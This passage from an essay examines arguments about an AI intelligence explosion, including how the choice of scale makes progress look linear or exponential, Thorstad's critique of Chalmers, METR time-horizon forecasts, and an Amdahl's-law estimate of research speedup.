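Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale, just as it does for an exponential gain. Under the Elo formula, the 242 points gained from ten times more computing power multiply a player's odds of winning by 10^(242 ÷ 400), or about 4. The odds are therefore proportional to computing power raised to the 0.6 power. If computing power doubles every two years, the odds rise by 52% every two years. The same chess results show linear progress on one of Felten's two scales and exponential progress on the other.

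A straight line may describe BP's oil exploration data well, but it can't continue indefinitely. On that line, three tenfold increases in computing power would add 129 percentage points to a success rate that can't exceed 100%.

Weather forecasting has the best measure of progress, because a degree of error is a real unit and zero error is a real zero. Even so, the shape of the progress depends on whether we care about error or precision, defined as 1 divided by the error. Suppose the average error starts at 2 °F and falls by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in computing power. After three increases the error is 1 °F, and after five it is a third of a degree. Over the same period, precision rises from 0.5 to 1 and then to 3, and it would become infinite after one more increase. Chaos in the atmosphere would stop the improvement long before that.

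Thorstad also makes a mathematical slip. He writes that if intelligence grows sublinearly in computing capacity (less than in proportion to it), exponential growth in intelligence would require capacity to grow faster than exponentially. That is true if intelligence gains one point per tenfold increase in capacity, but not if it grows with the square root of capacity. The square root is also sublinear, but it still grows exponentially when capacity does, only more slowly, as the first table shows. Sublinear returns therefore don't rule out exponential growth. The square-root relationship is an example of a power law. Power laws are common, and they include the scaling laws for language models' prediction error.

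People who predict an explosion do no better by this standard. Chalmers's 10% gains need a scale with a true zero, and he doesn't provide one. Walsh admits that whether intelligence grows exponentially "depends entirely on the scale", but assumes that a reasonable scale exists. His example of diminishing returns has the same weakness. Relabelling each score x as 1 ÷ (2 − x) turns 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 into 1, 2, 4 and 8. The machines stay in the same order, but their scores now double with every generation.

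Thorstad's best argument still holds, because it concerns who has to provide the evidence. An intelligence explosion is an extraordinary prediction, and the people who make it haven't supplied a measure of intelligence that has been growing in the way the prediction requires. He also shows that extrapolation can fail even with a perfect scale. The world's population can be counted exactly, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. It is a little over eight billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

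### What if small differences matter a lot?

A defender of the intelligence explosion could reply that steady gains on a test may have dramatic effects in the world. Chalmers argued that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. A large return at that stage is poor evidence that returns will stay large through many rounds of self-improvement. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but couldn't have designed a computer. And if the argument is about design skill, it isn't obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was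 small, or that Turing's machines had any design skill.

This is a good answer to Chalmers, because an explosion requires each designer to produce a better designer, and Turing's computer couldn't design anything. But small differences can have large effects without any feedback, as in Guinn's own examples from chess and the stock market. Even linear progress should therefore worry anyone who has to compete with the machine, though it doesn't imply that the machine will improve itself.

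### Forecasts that need no total

Most practical questions about the future of AI don't require us to measure how much intelligence a model has. We can forecast whether a model will be able to do particular tasks, and check the forecast when the model is available.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes on METR's tasks. If horizons double every four months, Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later in February 2026, should have had a horizon of about seven and a half hours. METR estimated 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. The forecast fell within that range, but the range is so wide that this was an easy test. The forecast could still have been wrong, and it didn't depend on what intelligence is or whether Opus 4.6 had twice as much of it. It applies only to tasks like METR's.

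The effect of AI on the speed of research can be forecast in a similar way. Suppose programming takes up 40% of an AI researcher's time and a new model makes it five times as fast. Amdahl's formula gives an overall speedup of 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.5 times. Even if programming took no time, the speedup would be only about 1.7 times. To make this forecast, a laboratory needs a record of how its researchers spend their time and a trial of the model on each kind of work. It also needs to check whether researchers change what they do when programming takes less time, since the formula holds only if they don't.

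Laboratories could look for Yudkowsky's feedback loop by timing a standard research project with each generation of models. Suppose the project takes people 12 months without AI, ten months with one generation, six with the next and five and a half with the one after that. The generations would have saved two months, four months and then only half a month, which would suggest that the returns had started to shrink. The comparison would be fair only if the projects were equally hard and the laboratory used the same number of people and chips each time, since a larger budget could also shorten the work.
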